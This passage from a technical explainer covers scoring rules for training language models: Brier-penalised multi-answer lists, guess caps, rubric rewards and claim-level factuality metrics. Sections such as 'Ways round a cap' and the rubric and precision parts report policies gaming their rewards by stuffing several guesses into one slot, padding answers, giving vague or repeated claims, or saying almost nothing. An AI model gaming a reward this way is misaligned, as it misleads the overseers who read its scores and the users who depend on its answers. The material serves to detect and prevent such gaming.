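| 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 67.60 |

All three factors stopped the overlong lists with a loss of less than one point. The strictest also caused what the paper calls reward degradation, so Lian and colleagues prefer the other two. The order of strictness changes for questions with one reference answer. With m = 1, both m/n and 1/(n − m + 1) become 1/n, which is divided credit. The logarithmic factor, otherwise the mildest, becomes zero for any list of two or more answers because log 1 is zero, so those lists earn no credit.

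### Asking for a probability with each guess

A list of cities doesn't tell the reader that Vienna is four times as likely as Rome. The policy can add a confidence to each guess, but the grader then needs a rule that makes honest confidence pay. The best known is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It penalizes a stated confidence q by its squared distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong:

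Brier penalty = (q − outcome)²

Suppose the true probability of being right is p. The penalty is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² otherwise. The average is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p. A policy that is right 40 per cent of the time therefore does best by stating 0.40, which gives an average penalty of 0.24. Stating 0.90 raises the average penalty to 0.49. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability minimizes the average penalty.

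The penalty needs to be the squared distance between q and the outcome. If it were the plain distance, the average penalty would be p + q(1 − 2p). At p = 0.40, this is smallest when q is 0, so the policy would do best by claiming to be certain that it is wrong.

The Brier penalty alone can't train a useful policy, because an absurd answer with a confidence of zero gets no penalty. Damani and colleagues therefore subtracted the penalty from a reward for correctness. When the stated confidence equals the true probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². Naming Vienna earns an expected 0.16 and naming Paris 0.0625, so the policy should choose its best answer and state its true confidence.

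### Multi-answer reinforcement learning

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, extended this reward to lists. The work also appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference under the title *Escaping the Mode*. The policy must give exactly K different answers, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty:

reward = (number correct) − (1/K) × Σ(qᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

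If two answers are the same after normalization, the whole reward becomes zero. For questions with one right answer, the policy also loses a separate reward for correct format if its confidences add up to more than 1. A second trained version omits confidences, and its reward is the number of correct answers. When a question has one right answer, this is any-match with K guesses, and the fixed K stops the list from growing.

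The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, with K = 3, on three datasets. DDXPlus describes patients who may each have several plausible diagnoses. HotPotQA-Modified has questions with one reference answer, but they removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it. MBPP has short programming tasks that different programs can solve. For comparison, they drew three separate answers from each model trained to give one answer.

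| Dataset | Reward includes confidence | Correct per set, single → multi | First-answer accuracy, single → multi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | No | 0.62 → 0.79 | 50% → 42% |
| DDXPlus | Yes | 0.65 → 0.77 | 55% → 43% |
| HotPotQA-Modified | No | 0.17 → 0.27 | 19% → 19% |
| HotPotQA-Modified | Yes | 0.22 → 0.27 | 17% → 19% |
| MBPP | No | 0.98 → 1.35 | 29% → 49% |
| MBPP | Yes | 0.89 → 1.38 | 27% → 48% |

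The sets contained more correct answers on all three datasets. They also required about half as many tokens or fewer, because the policy reasoned once instead of three times. The paper's formula for the third column divides by K, so no value should exceed 1, but the MBPP figures do. Comparisons between datasets may therefore be unreliable, though comparisons within a row should still be sound.

First-answer accuracy fell by 8 and 12 points on DDXPlus. Training probably did not cause all of the drop, because the model trained for single answers without confidence also had a first-answer accuracy of 42 per cent when given the multi-answer prompt. The order of the answers doesn't affect the reward, so the policy isn't trained to put its best answer first. In one published example, the policy's first answer, pulmonary embolism, was not an accepted diagnosis, but its next two, pneumonia and tuberculosis,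 were. A builder who needs a good first answer could add a separate reward for it.

On MBPP, first-answer accuracy rose by about 20 points. With the multi-answer prompt but no multi-answer training, it reached only 34 to 37 per cent, so much of the gain came from training.

The confidences were accurate on DDXPlus but not on HotPotQA-Modified. Puri and colleagues grouped first answers by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. On DDXPlus the gap was 0.01 with the Brier term and 0.16 without it. On HotPotQA-Modified it was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the single-answer model trained with confidences. The policy's three confidences tended to add up to 1, although fewer than 30 per cent of its lists contained the right answer, so accurate confidences would have added up to less than 0.3 on average. The rule on totals discourages totals above 1 but not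 a total of exactly 1, and the Brier term did not correct this tendency.

### Why K has to stay fixed

Puri's formula would fail if the policy could choose K. The following calculation applies the formula to the treaty question, with honest confidences. It is not from the paper.

If the policy names only Vienna, with a confidence of 0.40, its expected reward is 0.40 − 0.24, or 0.16. If it also lists Atlantis with a confidence of zero, the expected number correct stays at 0.40 and the new answer's Brier penalty is zero. But the average penalty falls to 0.24/2, or 0.12, so the expected reward rises to 0.28. Listing nine imaginary cities instead of one would raise it to 0.376. In general, if B is the sum of the penalties for a list of K answers, adding an impossible answer with zero confidence raises the reward by B/K − B/(K + 1), which is positive whenever B is positive. The ban on repeated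 answers doesn't prevent this, because the policy can invent as many different cities as it likes.

Summing the penalties instead of averaging them removes the dilution. Each guess adds p² to the expected reward, so Atlantis adds nothing. Every real city would still add something, however unlikely it is, so if K is free, the rule also needs a fixed deduction, k, for each guess. A guess then raises the expected reward only if p² > k. With k = 0.04, p must exceed 0.20. Lists of one to four cities have expected rewards of 0.12, 0.1425, 0.125 and 0.095, so two cities are best again. Honest confidence still maximizes the expected reward because k doesn't depend on q. This fix follows from the arithmetic, and a builder would have to test it in training.

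With K fixed at 3, a policy that is sure of Vienna must still list two other cities. This does little harm if the policy gives them confidences near zero and the interface hides such answers. Raising K also brings in weaker guesses. On DDXPlus, Puri's coverage measure fell from 0.78 at K = 2 to 0.62 at K = 5. If these figures are the correct share of each list, as the formula implies, the number of correct diagnoses per list still rose from about 1.6 to 3.1.

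### Caps on guesses

*ProtoQA* (Boratko, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents a test built around two kinds of cap. It uses questions like those on the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Name something that people usually do before they leave the house for work." The researchers asked 100 people each question and grouped equivalent answers. For this question, 43 people mentioned washing, 30 mentioned breakfast, and the rest fell into smaller groups. A model gives a ranked list, and each item that matches a group earns one point for each person in that group.

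A program assigns each item to at most one group and credits each group only once, choosing the assignment with the highest total. "Take a shower" and "have a bath" fall in the same group, so together they earn 43 points, while "take a shower" and "eat eggs" earn 73. The final score is the list's total as a percentage of the highest total possible for a list of the permitted length. With two answers allowed, the first pair scores 59 per cent and the second scores 100 per cent.

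The Max Answers cap counts only the first k items. The Max Incorrect cap instead lets the list continue until it has k items that match no group. Max Incorrect suits questions with an unknown number of right answers, because right answers don't count toward its limit. For a question with one right answer, it is no stricter than Max Answers. The right answer earns credit under Max Incorrect only if fewer than k wrong ones come before it, so it must be among the first k items, as under Max Answers.

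A cap limits how much a policy can gain from listing, but it does not penalize guesses within the limit. With any-match and a cap of two, the policy will name Vienna and Paris for an expected score of 0.65. It will name a second city even when it is 97 per cent sure of the first. A cap works best as a backstop to a penalty on guesses, or when the user wants a fixed number of items.

It also depends on the program that matches answers to groups. Boratko and colleagues tested three such programs against assignments made by people. The last two columns show scores for a single answer.

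| Matcher | Its matches that were right | True matches it found | Search-based model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same text | 100% | 47% | 2.1 | 78.4 |
| Dictionary synonyms | 99.6% | 58% | 3.4 | 78.4 |
| Similarity of RoBERTa vectors | 76% | 66% | 49.1 | 81.2 |

The search-based model picked phrases from Reddit posts. When it was asked for something around the house that people often replace, its first four answers were "tune", "time", "name" and "song". The loosest matcher, which uses a language model to compare meanings, raised the search-based model's score from 2.1 to 49.1 with only one answer allowed, while people's scores barely changed. A strict cap can't compensate for a matcher that accepts irrelevant answers. The researchers recommend the synonym matcher.

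### Ways round a cap

A policy can put several guesses in one list item. If the cap is two items and the grader only checks whether the right name appears, answering "Vienna or Paris" and then "Berlin or Rome" raises the expected score from 0.65 to 0.90. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained a model to give single answers, with full credit for any answer that contained the reference, and the model began to put several answers in the box meant for one. An LLM judge that penalized this passed 25 per cent of the model's short answers, compared with 43 per cent before training. The model also began to put several answers in single items of its lists, and its accuracy on lists fell from 40 to 4 per cent.

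A model can still list several plausible answers within a length cap. *CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service. The policy learned to add clauses naming several things the user might have meant, all within the limit, because the relevance model gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared more words with the videos. The grader also received only the text up to the limit, so writing past it carried no penalty. The developers added two factors to the reward. One lowers the reward as a query exceeds a target length set below the cap, and the other lowers it whenever the cap cuts the text off.

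Listing near-duplicates is a second way to game the score. If a grader gives a point for each item that matches, "Vienna" and "Wien" earn an expected 0.80, more than the 0.65 for Vienna and Paris. Under such a rule, rewording the best guess always has a higher expected score than adding an honest second guess. Puri and colleagues counted two programs as different if their syntax trees, which represent the structure of the code, differed. In their example of three distinct programs, two convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in whether they first store the text in variables. Some of the extra correct programs on MBPP may therefore be the same solution written twice, although this can't explain the rise in first-answer accuracy.

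The emotion experiment showed that merging duplicates without a penalty is not enough. A second wording of the same answer is another chance to match the reference, so the grader should count it as a wrong guess or let it use up a slot.

A policy can also give one vague category, such as "a European capital", which covers all four cities in a single slot and is right at least 90 per cent of the time. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues simplified their judge's prompt, the model learned to give vague or grouped answers. Its training reward rose, while its reciprocal-rank score under the full judge fell from 48.7 to 26.2. The judge prompt should require each item to be as specific as the reference and to contain only one answer.

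### Matching the rule to the purpose

| What the user needs | Scoring rule | Limit | Result for the treaty question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One definite answer | Credit for a single right answer, none for a list | One guess | Vienna |
| An answer only if it is reliable | Charge of t/(1 − t), with zero for declining | One guess | "I don't know" at t = 0.5 |
| A few candidates to check | Charge based on the cost of checking | A cap as a backstop | Vienna and Paris at a charge of 0.25 |
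| Few missed possibilities | A low charge, or F-beta with β = 2 | What the reader can check | Four cities at a charge of 0.05, three with F-beta |
| Varied answers to an open question | Credit for each group of equivalent answers once | Max Answers or Max Incorrect | Not applicable |
| Probabilities for a later decision | Number correct minus the average Brier penalty | A fixed K | K cities with confidences |

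None of the training experiments described here used a penalty per wrong guess, so the case for it rests on the arithmetic. A builder can easily check that arithmetic by asking the starting policy for ranked lists of five on a few hundred questions and counting how often the right answer comes first, second, third and so on. Those rates replace 0.40, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10 in the formulas and show which list length each rule would favour on average. The builder should also calculate the rates separately for easy and hard questions, because a rule that favours one guess on easy questions may favour five on hard ones.

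## Writing rubrics for long answers without rewarding everything that could be said

Penalties for each guess and limits on the number of guesses work when a grader can count the guesses. They are harder to apply to a question such as "How do I remove a tick from my leg?", where a good answer needs several sentences and there are many ways to get it wrong. For such questions, developers usually have an LLM judge apply a rubric instead.

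### How a rubric becomes a reward

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the general form of a rubric reward as a weighted sum, in which each criterion's weight multiplies the answer's mark on it. The mark can be a yes or no, or one of several levels. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI, uses yes-or-no marks and allows negative weights for faults:

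reward = (total weight of wanted items included + total size of the negative weights for faults avoided) / (total size of all weights)

The result is always between 0 and 1. A short rubric for the tick question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says to use fine-tipped tweezers | 5 |
| Says to grip the tick close to the skin | 3 |
| Says to pull steadily upwards | 3 |
| Says to clean the bite afterwards | 2 |
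| Says to see a doctor if a rash or fever follows | 4 |
| Recommends burning the tick off | −3 |

An answer that gives only the first four steps earns 13 points for them and 3 for not recommending fire, so it scores 16/20, or 0.80. A longer answer adds the advice about the doctor, then suggests a hot match in case the tweezers fail. It gains 4 points for the advice and loses 3 for the match, so the dangerous answer scores higher, at 17/20, or 0.85.

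The first five criteria are presence-based, meaning an answer meets them by including something, and the last is absence-based, meaning an answer meets it by avoiding a fault. If a rubric had only presence-based criteria and the judge applied them perfectly, adding text to an answer would almost never lower its score, because the required statements would still be there. The exceptions are criteria with an upper limit, such as "lists exactly three symptoms", and additions that contradict the original answer.

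### A strong judge with a one-sided rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical questions in some runs and 19,806 science questions in others. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection generated automatically from reference answers. In each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The runs otherwise had the same settings. Three frontier models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results.

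The first experiment dealt with the judge's errors, such as crediting criteria that all three frontier models rejected. The second tested whether a rubric can mislead even when a strong judge applies it. For the medical run with the strong judge, the researchers compared the model's answers to 500 questions before and after training. The three frontier models judged each pair of answers with and without the rubric. Without it, they saw each pair in both orders and rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then overall.

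The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when they used the rubric, and the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when they did not. Excluding ties, the rubric changed their choice from the untrained model to the trained one on 304 of 432 questions, or 70 per cent.

| Quality, rated without the rubric | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
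| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Each of the three judges preferred the untrained model on 68 to 73 per cent of the questions. The other runs had the same problem, and a weak judge made it worse. The overall rating fell by 2.26 points in the medical run with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. The science run with the strong judge lost the least, 0.31 points, but its answers beat the untrained model's only 37.6 per cent of the time.

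The prompt for judging without a rubric included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Most readers would agree with that instruction, but it means this result only partly reflects the judges' own preference. The scale for factual correctness is also based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 3 for three or four. A longer answer with the same proportion of errors therefore gets a lower rating. That makes sense for medical advice, but it doesn't show that individual statements became less reliable.

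### What the rubrics paid for

To find an explanation, the researchers had a language model classify all 12,956 rubric criteria for the 500 questions, about 26 per question, by type. The table shows each type's share of the total weight and how often the answers met criteria of that type.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
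| Lists certain items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Gives a safety warning | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or layout | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Contains no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids a stated fault | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

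The remaining 1.1 per cent of the weight fit neither group. Before training, the answers missed 72.4 per cent of the presence-based weight, so they could gain up to 65 points on a 100-point scale by including more. They met about half of the absence-based weight, so they could lose at most 4.4 points by adding faults. These figures roughly indicate the policy's incentives at the start of training.

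Safety warnings rose the most, by almost 35 percentage points, but the judges without the rubric rated the answers slightly less safe than before. A policy can satisfy many of these criteria by adding a stock sentence about consulting a doctor, whatever else the answer says.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To see whether length and rubric credit rose together, the researchers compared each question's answers at eight points in training. They didn't pool the questions because hard ones tend to have both low rubric scores and many errors, which makes higher scores seem to go with fewer errors. Within a question, the correlation between length and presence-based credit was 0.53, and between length and absence-based credit it was zero. Presence-based credit also rose with the number of false claims, with a correlation of 0.20, but not with the share of claims that were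 false. The answers that earned more credit probably contained more errors because they made more claims.

Mahmoud's team stress that these links are correlational. Two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other, and comparing answers to the same question doesn't remove that problem. They also trained only once per setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary with a different random seed. Their reference judges are models that may share blind spots. The direct test would be to train with rubrics that put more weight on faults, which they leave as a next step.

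### The same model on HealthBench

The researchers repeated the analysis on HealthBench, an OpenAI test of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Some criteria deduct points, such as one for placing a hormonal contraceptive under a non-hormonal heading. Absence-based criteria account for 22.5 per cent of the weight and presence-based criteria for 76.1 per cent.

The results were similar but milder. Presence-based credit rose from 40.6 to 49.3 per cent, while absence-based credit stayed at about 71 per cent. Answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. Without the rubric, judges rated completeness 0.84 points higher, conciseness 1.38 lower, factual correctness 0.42 lower and overall quality 0.24 lower. Excluding ties, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 68 per cent of questions, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 57 per cent.

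According to the paper, this is consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the rubrics can't be the whole explanation, because the ratings that judges gave without them fell less than in the first comparison. The model never trained on HealthBench, so the rubrics didn't influence its answers or those ratings. The ratings may have fallen less because the answers grew less on these questions.

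HealthBench's own score divides the points earned, minus any penalties, by the total positive points. On that measure, the trained model improved from 21.2 to 30.8 out of 100. A builder who checked the training run with only this score would have judged it a clear success. The score is independent of the training rubrics, but it comes from another rubric that mainly rewards answers for what they include.

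### Why faults are harder to list than wanted content

A rubric writer can find items to reward by reading a few good answers about ticks, but the faults to penalize depend on what a policy might write. It could recommend petroleum jelly, nail varnish, twisting the tweezers or waiting for the tick to drop off. The rubric above penalizes none of these, so an answer with all five wanted items and a tip to use petroleum jelly scores 1.00.

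Faults are also harder for a judge to check. To verify that an answer mentions tweezers, a judge only has to find the word, whereas "contains no false statements" requires it to assess every claim. Common advice on writing rubrics favours the first kind of criterion. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from a prompt that asks for everything a perfect response would include. The prompt warns against rubrics made up entirely of "the response mentions A" and "the response mentions B". But it also rejects "the response must be accurate" as too vague and rules out criteria that a judge would have to search elsewhere to check. Each of these rules makes grading more reliable, but together they discourage the general criteria that could catch an unexpected error.

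### Negative criteria and a general rule against excess

The most direct remedy is to add negative criteria for the faults that matter most, with weights that reflect how often the judge will catch each fault. As with the penalty per wrong guess, if a claim earns 4 points when right and loses 4 when wrong, including it raises the expected score only if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If the judge catches only half the wrong claims, that threshold drops to about 33 per cent.

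A yes-or-no criterion also penalises only the first false statement in an answer. In the medical run with the strong judge, answers failed the "no false statements" criteria about 60 per cent of the time even after training, so in most cases those criteria no longer discouraged further errors. Marks with several levels, which Shan and Shao describe as a middle ground between checklists and free-text criticism, would leave room to penalise a second or third error.

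Since nobody can list every fault, a rubric also needs a general criterion. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, added one to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100, after their early models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. To meet it, a response must directly address the request without excessive or off-topic information, and its tone must suit the context.

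How much such a criterion matters depends on the rest of the rubric. One of the published checklists has five items with weights of 100, 90, 80, 75 and 75, and the last two already require a concise text without irrelevant information. With the general criterion added, 48 per cent of the total weight goes to discouraging excess. In a rubric with 26 equally weighted criteria, one more would carry less than 4 per cent of the weight. To give a general criterion a fifth of the total, a builder has to set its weight at a quarter of the sum of the others. Splitting the general criterion in two would also be better, because judges often credit a criterion when an answer meets only one part of it.

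The same team tried to base checklists on actual failures. They collected answers of varying quality from four small models, then had a larger model list the ways an answer could fail and turn each into a yes-or-no question. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, they preferred these failure-based checklists 56 per cent of the time and checklists written from the instruction alone 38 per cent of the time. Training on the failure-based checklists also worked better on two of three tests of instruction following. On the strictest measure of one test, the model satisfied every constraint in 71.4 per cent of prompts before training, 72.8 per cent after training on the instruction-only checklists and 75.3 per cent after training on the failure-based ones.

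There is some evidence that these gains did not come from padding. On Arena-Hard, a test based on users' requests, the win rate rose from 51.3 to 54.6 per cent, and from 42.8 to 48.4 per cent after adjusting for style. On AlpacaEval, a similar test, the win rate adjusted for length rose only from 36.2 to 37.1 per cent. A conventional reward model did better on both tests under the same training procedure, but worse on instruction following. None of the main results isolates the effect of the general criterion. The team also used DPO on a fixed set of answers, which gives a policy less chance to find a rubric's weaknesses than GRPO does.

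### Refining a rubric by contrasting strong answers

Zhang and colleagues note in *Chasing the Tail* that training disproportionately favours the highest-scoring answers. With a penalty of strength λ on drift from the starting policy, the ideal trained policy multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. At λ = 0.1, the multiplier for an answer with a reward of 0.9 is 55 times that for an answer with a reward of 0.5. Errors in grading the top answers therefore distort training most. In the paper's calculations, a grader that ranked only the best 10 per cent of answers correctly still led to nearly ideal results at moderate drift.

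Their method looks for criteria that separate good answers from slightly better ones:

1. Collect answers to the question from strong models.
2. Score them with the current rubric and take the top two.
3. Have a language model identify what distinguishes the two, and revise the rubric accordingly.
4. Repeat with the revised rubric.

The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 health questions. With the initial rubrics, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to those of a stronger model, Qwen3-8B, 21.7 per cent of the time. With rubrics refined on four varied pairs of strong answers, this win rate rose to 34.4 per cent, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. The team deliberately used GPT-4.1 to write the rubrics as well, which kept the training target and the test consistent but makes the win rate less independent.

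In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. The refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it.

This method probably does little to correct the imbalance between wanted content and faults. Among the revisions to the health rubrics, 16.7 per cent required an explicit statement or justification and only 6.6 per cent added a penalty or prohibition. In the paper's worked example, the new criterion adds another item to include, a mention of urgent imaging. The method added penalties somewhat more often when it compared answers from a weaker model. A builder worried about padding could therefore compare a concise strong answer with a bloated one that scores the same, and ask what the bloated one should have left out.

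### Length adjustment in OpenAI's later health tests

OpenAI's later test, HealthBench Professional, does adjust scores for length, deducting 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of 22 models on health tasks, uses the test's original scoring rules and reports length-adjusted scores.

The original HealthBench now also has length-adjusted scores. LLMReference's *HealthBench* page of published results ranks models by adjusted score where one is available. Its top entry, from OpenAI's system card for a preview of GPT-5.6, has an adjusted score of 57.0, a raw score of 55.6 and an average answer length of 1,764 characters. The adjusted score is higher than the raw one, so the adjustment can't simply be a deduction for exceeding a length limit.

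A length deduction at the HealthBench Professional rate would still have left Mahmoud and colleagues' trained model with a higher rubric score than before training, although judges without the rubric rated it lower overall. Based on average answer lengths, the deduction would have removed about 11 of the 13.5 points the model gained on the RubricHub questions and about 4 of the 9.6 it gained on HealthBench. A length deduction also penalizes a false sentence as much as a useful one of the same length, so it can support criteria about errors but not replace them.

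### Rewriting a small rubric

The tick rubric needs three changes. A criterion against any method other than pulling the tick out can replace the one about burning, so that the rubric also covers petroleum jelly and nail varnish. A second criterion penalizes other false or unsafe statements, with one deduction for the first error and a further deduction for a second. The word "other" keeps the judge from counting the same mistake under both criteria. A third criterion penalizes material that doesn't help the person remove the tick or look after the bite.

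| Criterion | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| The five wanted items, 17 points in total | 17 | 17 |
| Recommends burning the tick off | −3 | Removed |
| Recommends any method other than pulling the tick out | None | −8 |
| Makes other false or unsafe statements | None | −3 for one, −6 for two or more |
| Includes material that doesn't help with the tick or the bite | None | −3 |

The negative weights now add up to 17 points, half of the total of 34. Four answers show the effect:

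| Answer | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| The first four steps only | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| All five wanted items | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All five, plus a hot match as a fallback | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| All five, plus petroleum jelly and a paragraph on tick species | 1.00 | 0.68 |

Adding the advice about the doctor still raises the score, but adding a dangerous method now lowers it below that of the four-step answer.

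The new weights create the opposite risk, of rewarding answers that say too little. An empty answer avoids every fault and scores 0.50, compared with 0.15 under the old rubric. An answer that only says to use tweezers still scores higher, at 0.65. But an answer with all five wanted items and every listed fault scores the same as an empty one, so a policy that often makes mistakes might learn to say very little. The builder can prevent this by giving zero to any answer that doesn't say how to remove the tick.

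Before training, the builder should score real answers from the starting policy with both rubrics and have a person read the answers whose rank changes most. The judge also needs a short list of correct facts about tick removal, because the new criteria require it to identify bad advice that the rubric doesn't name.

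## Balancing coverage against precision in long answers

A rubric can penalize only the faults that its writer listed or that a judge notices. A grader can instead split an answer into statements and check each one. The share that pass is the answer's precision. Combining precision with coverage means that every extra statement risks lowering the score.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that many later graders follow. A language model splits an answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A checker then looks for support for each fact in a knowledge source such as Wikipedia:

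score of an answer = supported facts / all facts

"Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and died in 1944" contains three facts: a birthplace, a birth year and a year of death. She died in 1934, so the sentence has a precision of 2/3. Deleting "and died in 1944" raises its precision to 1.

A policy can raise its precision by saying less. *FActScore* averages only over the questions that a model answers, and notes that a model may score higher by declining more often or stating fewer facts. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that about 94.5 per cent of the facts in a model's biographies were correct when it was asked for 100 words, compared with 92.2 per cent at 200 words and 90.5 per cent at about 500. A policy trained on precision alone could therefore gain about four percentage points by writing 100 words instead of 500.

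Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* They retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods for improving factual accuracy and tested the resulting models in the same way. The model trained with FAITH, on short question-and-answer data, answered requests for biographies so briefly that its replies averaged 0.6 claims and 0.4 supported claims. Yet it had the highest precision of all, 37.4 per cent against 35.1 for the original model.

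Precision also depends on how researchers score answers without any claims. On a set of general instructions, FAITH's precision was 10.1 per cent when those answers counted as zero and 78.1 per cent when the researchers excluded them. A builder who uses precision as a reward should give such answers zero, or the policy may learn to write nothing that a grader can check.

### Obvious and repeated facts

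A policy can also keep its answers long and fill them with facts that are almost certainly true. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Core*, fine-tuned two models to do this. One version wrote biographies full of obvious statements, such as that a footballer plays football. The other repeated easy facts in different words. The last column of the table shows the scores after applying Core, the filter that the researchers propose. (It has nothing to do with CoRe, the query-rewriting system with almost the same name.)

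| Biographies | FActScore | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 is a much older and weaker model, yet by saying almost nothing specific it outscored Mistral's ordinary biographies by 28 points.

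Core runs between the splitting and checking steps. It first estimates how probable each claim would seem to someone who knew only what is true of nearly every subject, such as that the person exists. It then weights each claim by the negative logarithm of that probability, so a claim with a probability of 0.95 weighs 0.05 and one with a probability of 0.01 weighs 4.6. Core drops claims that follow from the basic facts. From the rest, it picks the set with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. "Michael Collins was a pilot" follows from "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11", so only the second claim counts. The checker then verifies only the chosen claims.

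This also blocks one kind of shotgun answer. If an answer says that a coin landed heads and tails, an ordinary splitter produces two claims, one of which is true, and the answer scores 50 per cent. Core selects the combined claim because it is far less probable than either part. The combined claim is false, so the answer scores zero. Core would probably not block "Mercury, Venus or Jupiter is the hottest planet", which is true as a whole.

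Core also lowers the scores of ordinary answers, most noticeably on medical questions, where Mistral's score fell from 83.4 to 71.3 per cent. The researchers tested Core on text designed to fool the original metric but did not train a policy against Core itself. Core still measures only precision, so an answer of one informative true sentence scores 100 per cent.

### Giving recall credit up to a limit

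To discourage very short answers, a grader needs some measure of recall. For most questions, nobody can list every fact that a good answer might contain. Jerry Wei and colleagues proposed a substitute in 2024, in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. They chose a number K and treated an answer with K supported facts as complete. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use the same formula. With S supported claims out of T:

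precision = S / T
recall = S / K, but never more than 1
F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer with no supported claims scores zero. The table gives the score of three invented answers at three values of K.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | K = 5 | K = 20 | K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | **1.00** | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Medium | 25 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.89 | **0.89** | 0.62 |
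| Padded | 60 | 42 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 | **0.82** |

Each answer wins at one value of K, so whoever chooses K also chooses how long the policy's answers should be.

While S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and adding a claim raises the expected score if the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The same rule applies to F1 for short guesses, where K is 1. F1@K therefore encourages a policy to guess while S is below K. At K = 40, for example, the medium answer scores 0.62, so a claim is worth adding if it has more than a 31 per cent chance of being supported.

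Once S reaches K, recall stays at 1 and the score depends only on precision. Another claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than the average claim so far. This discourages wild guesses but not filler. Adding 20 obvious facts to the medium answer at K = 20 raises its precision from 0.80 to 0.89 and its score from 0.89 to 0.94. The cap on recall therefore needs to be combined with a method like Core.

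K often depends on other models' answers. Song, Kim and Iyyer set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. The median ranged from 11 for everyday chatbot requests to 32 for a set of questions written to need long answers. Because K counts all claims but recall counts only supported ones, an answer of median length with half its claims supported has a recall of 0.5. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favours longer answers and penalizes brief ones if other models add background. Amatya and colleagues found that using a different group of models to set K changed F1@K by more than 0.1 for the same answers.

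Deriving K from the question is safer. When the prompt supplies the claims an answer must include, *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets K to the number of those claims. For open questions, *Beyond Precision* (2026) retrieves documents on the subject, extracts reference facts from them and measures how many the answer covers. Off-topic facts then don't increase recall, although the result depends on what the search finds.

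### What a policy did with a factuality reward

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used claim checking as a reward for reinforcement learning. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes to check an answer, too slow for training, so they rebuilt it to take less than five seconds. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 questions with a reward that has three parts:

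reward = S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

The first part measures precision, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep answers relevant. The researchers tried several combinations and tested the trained models on six sets of questions. In the table, the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

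| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
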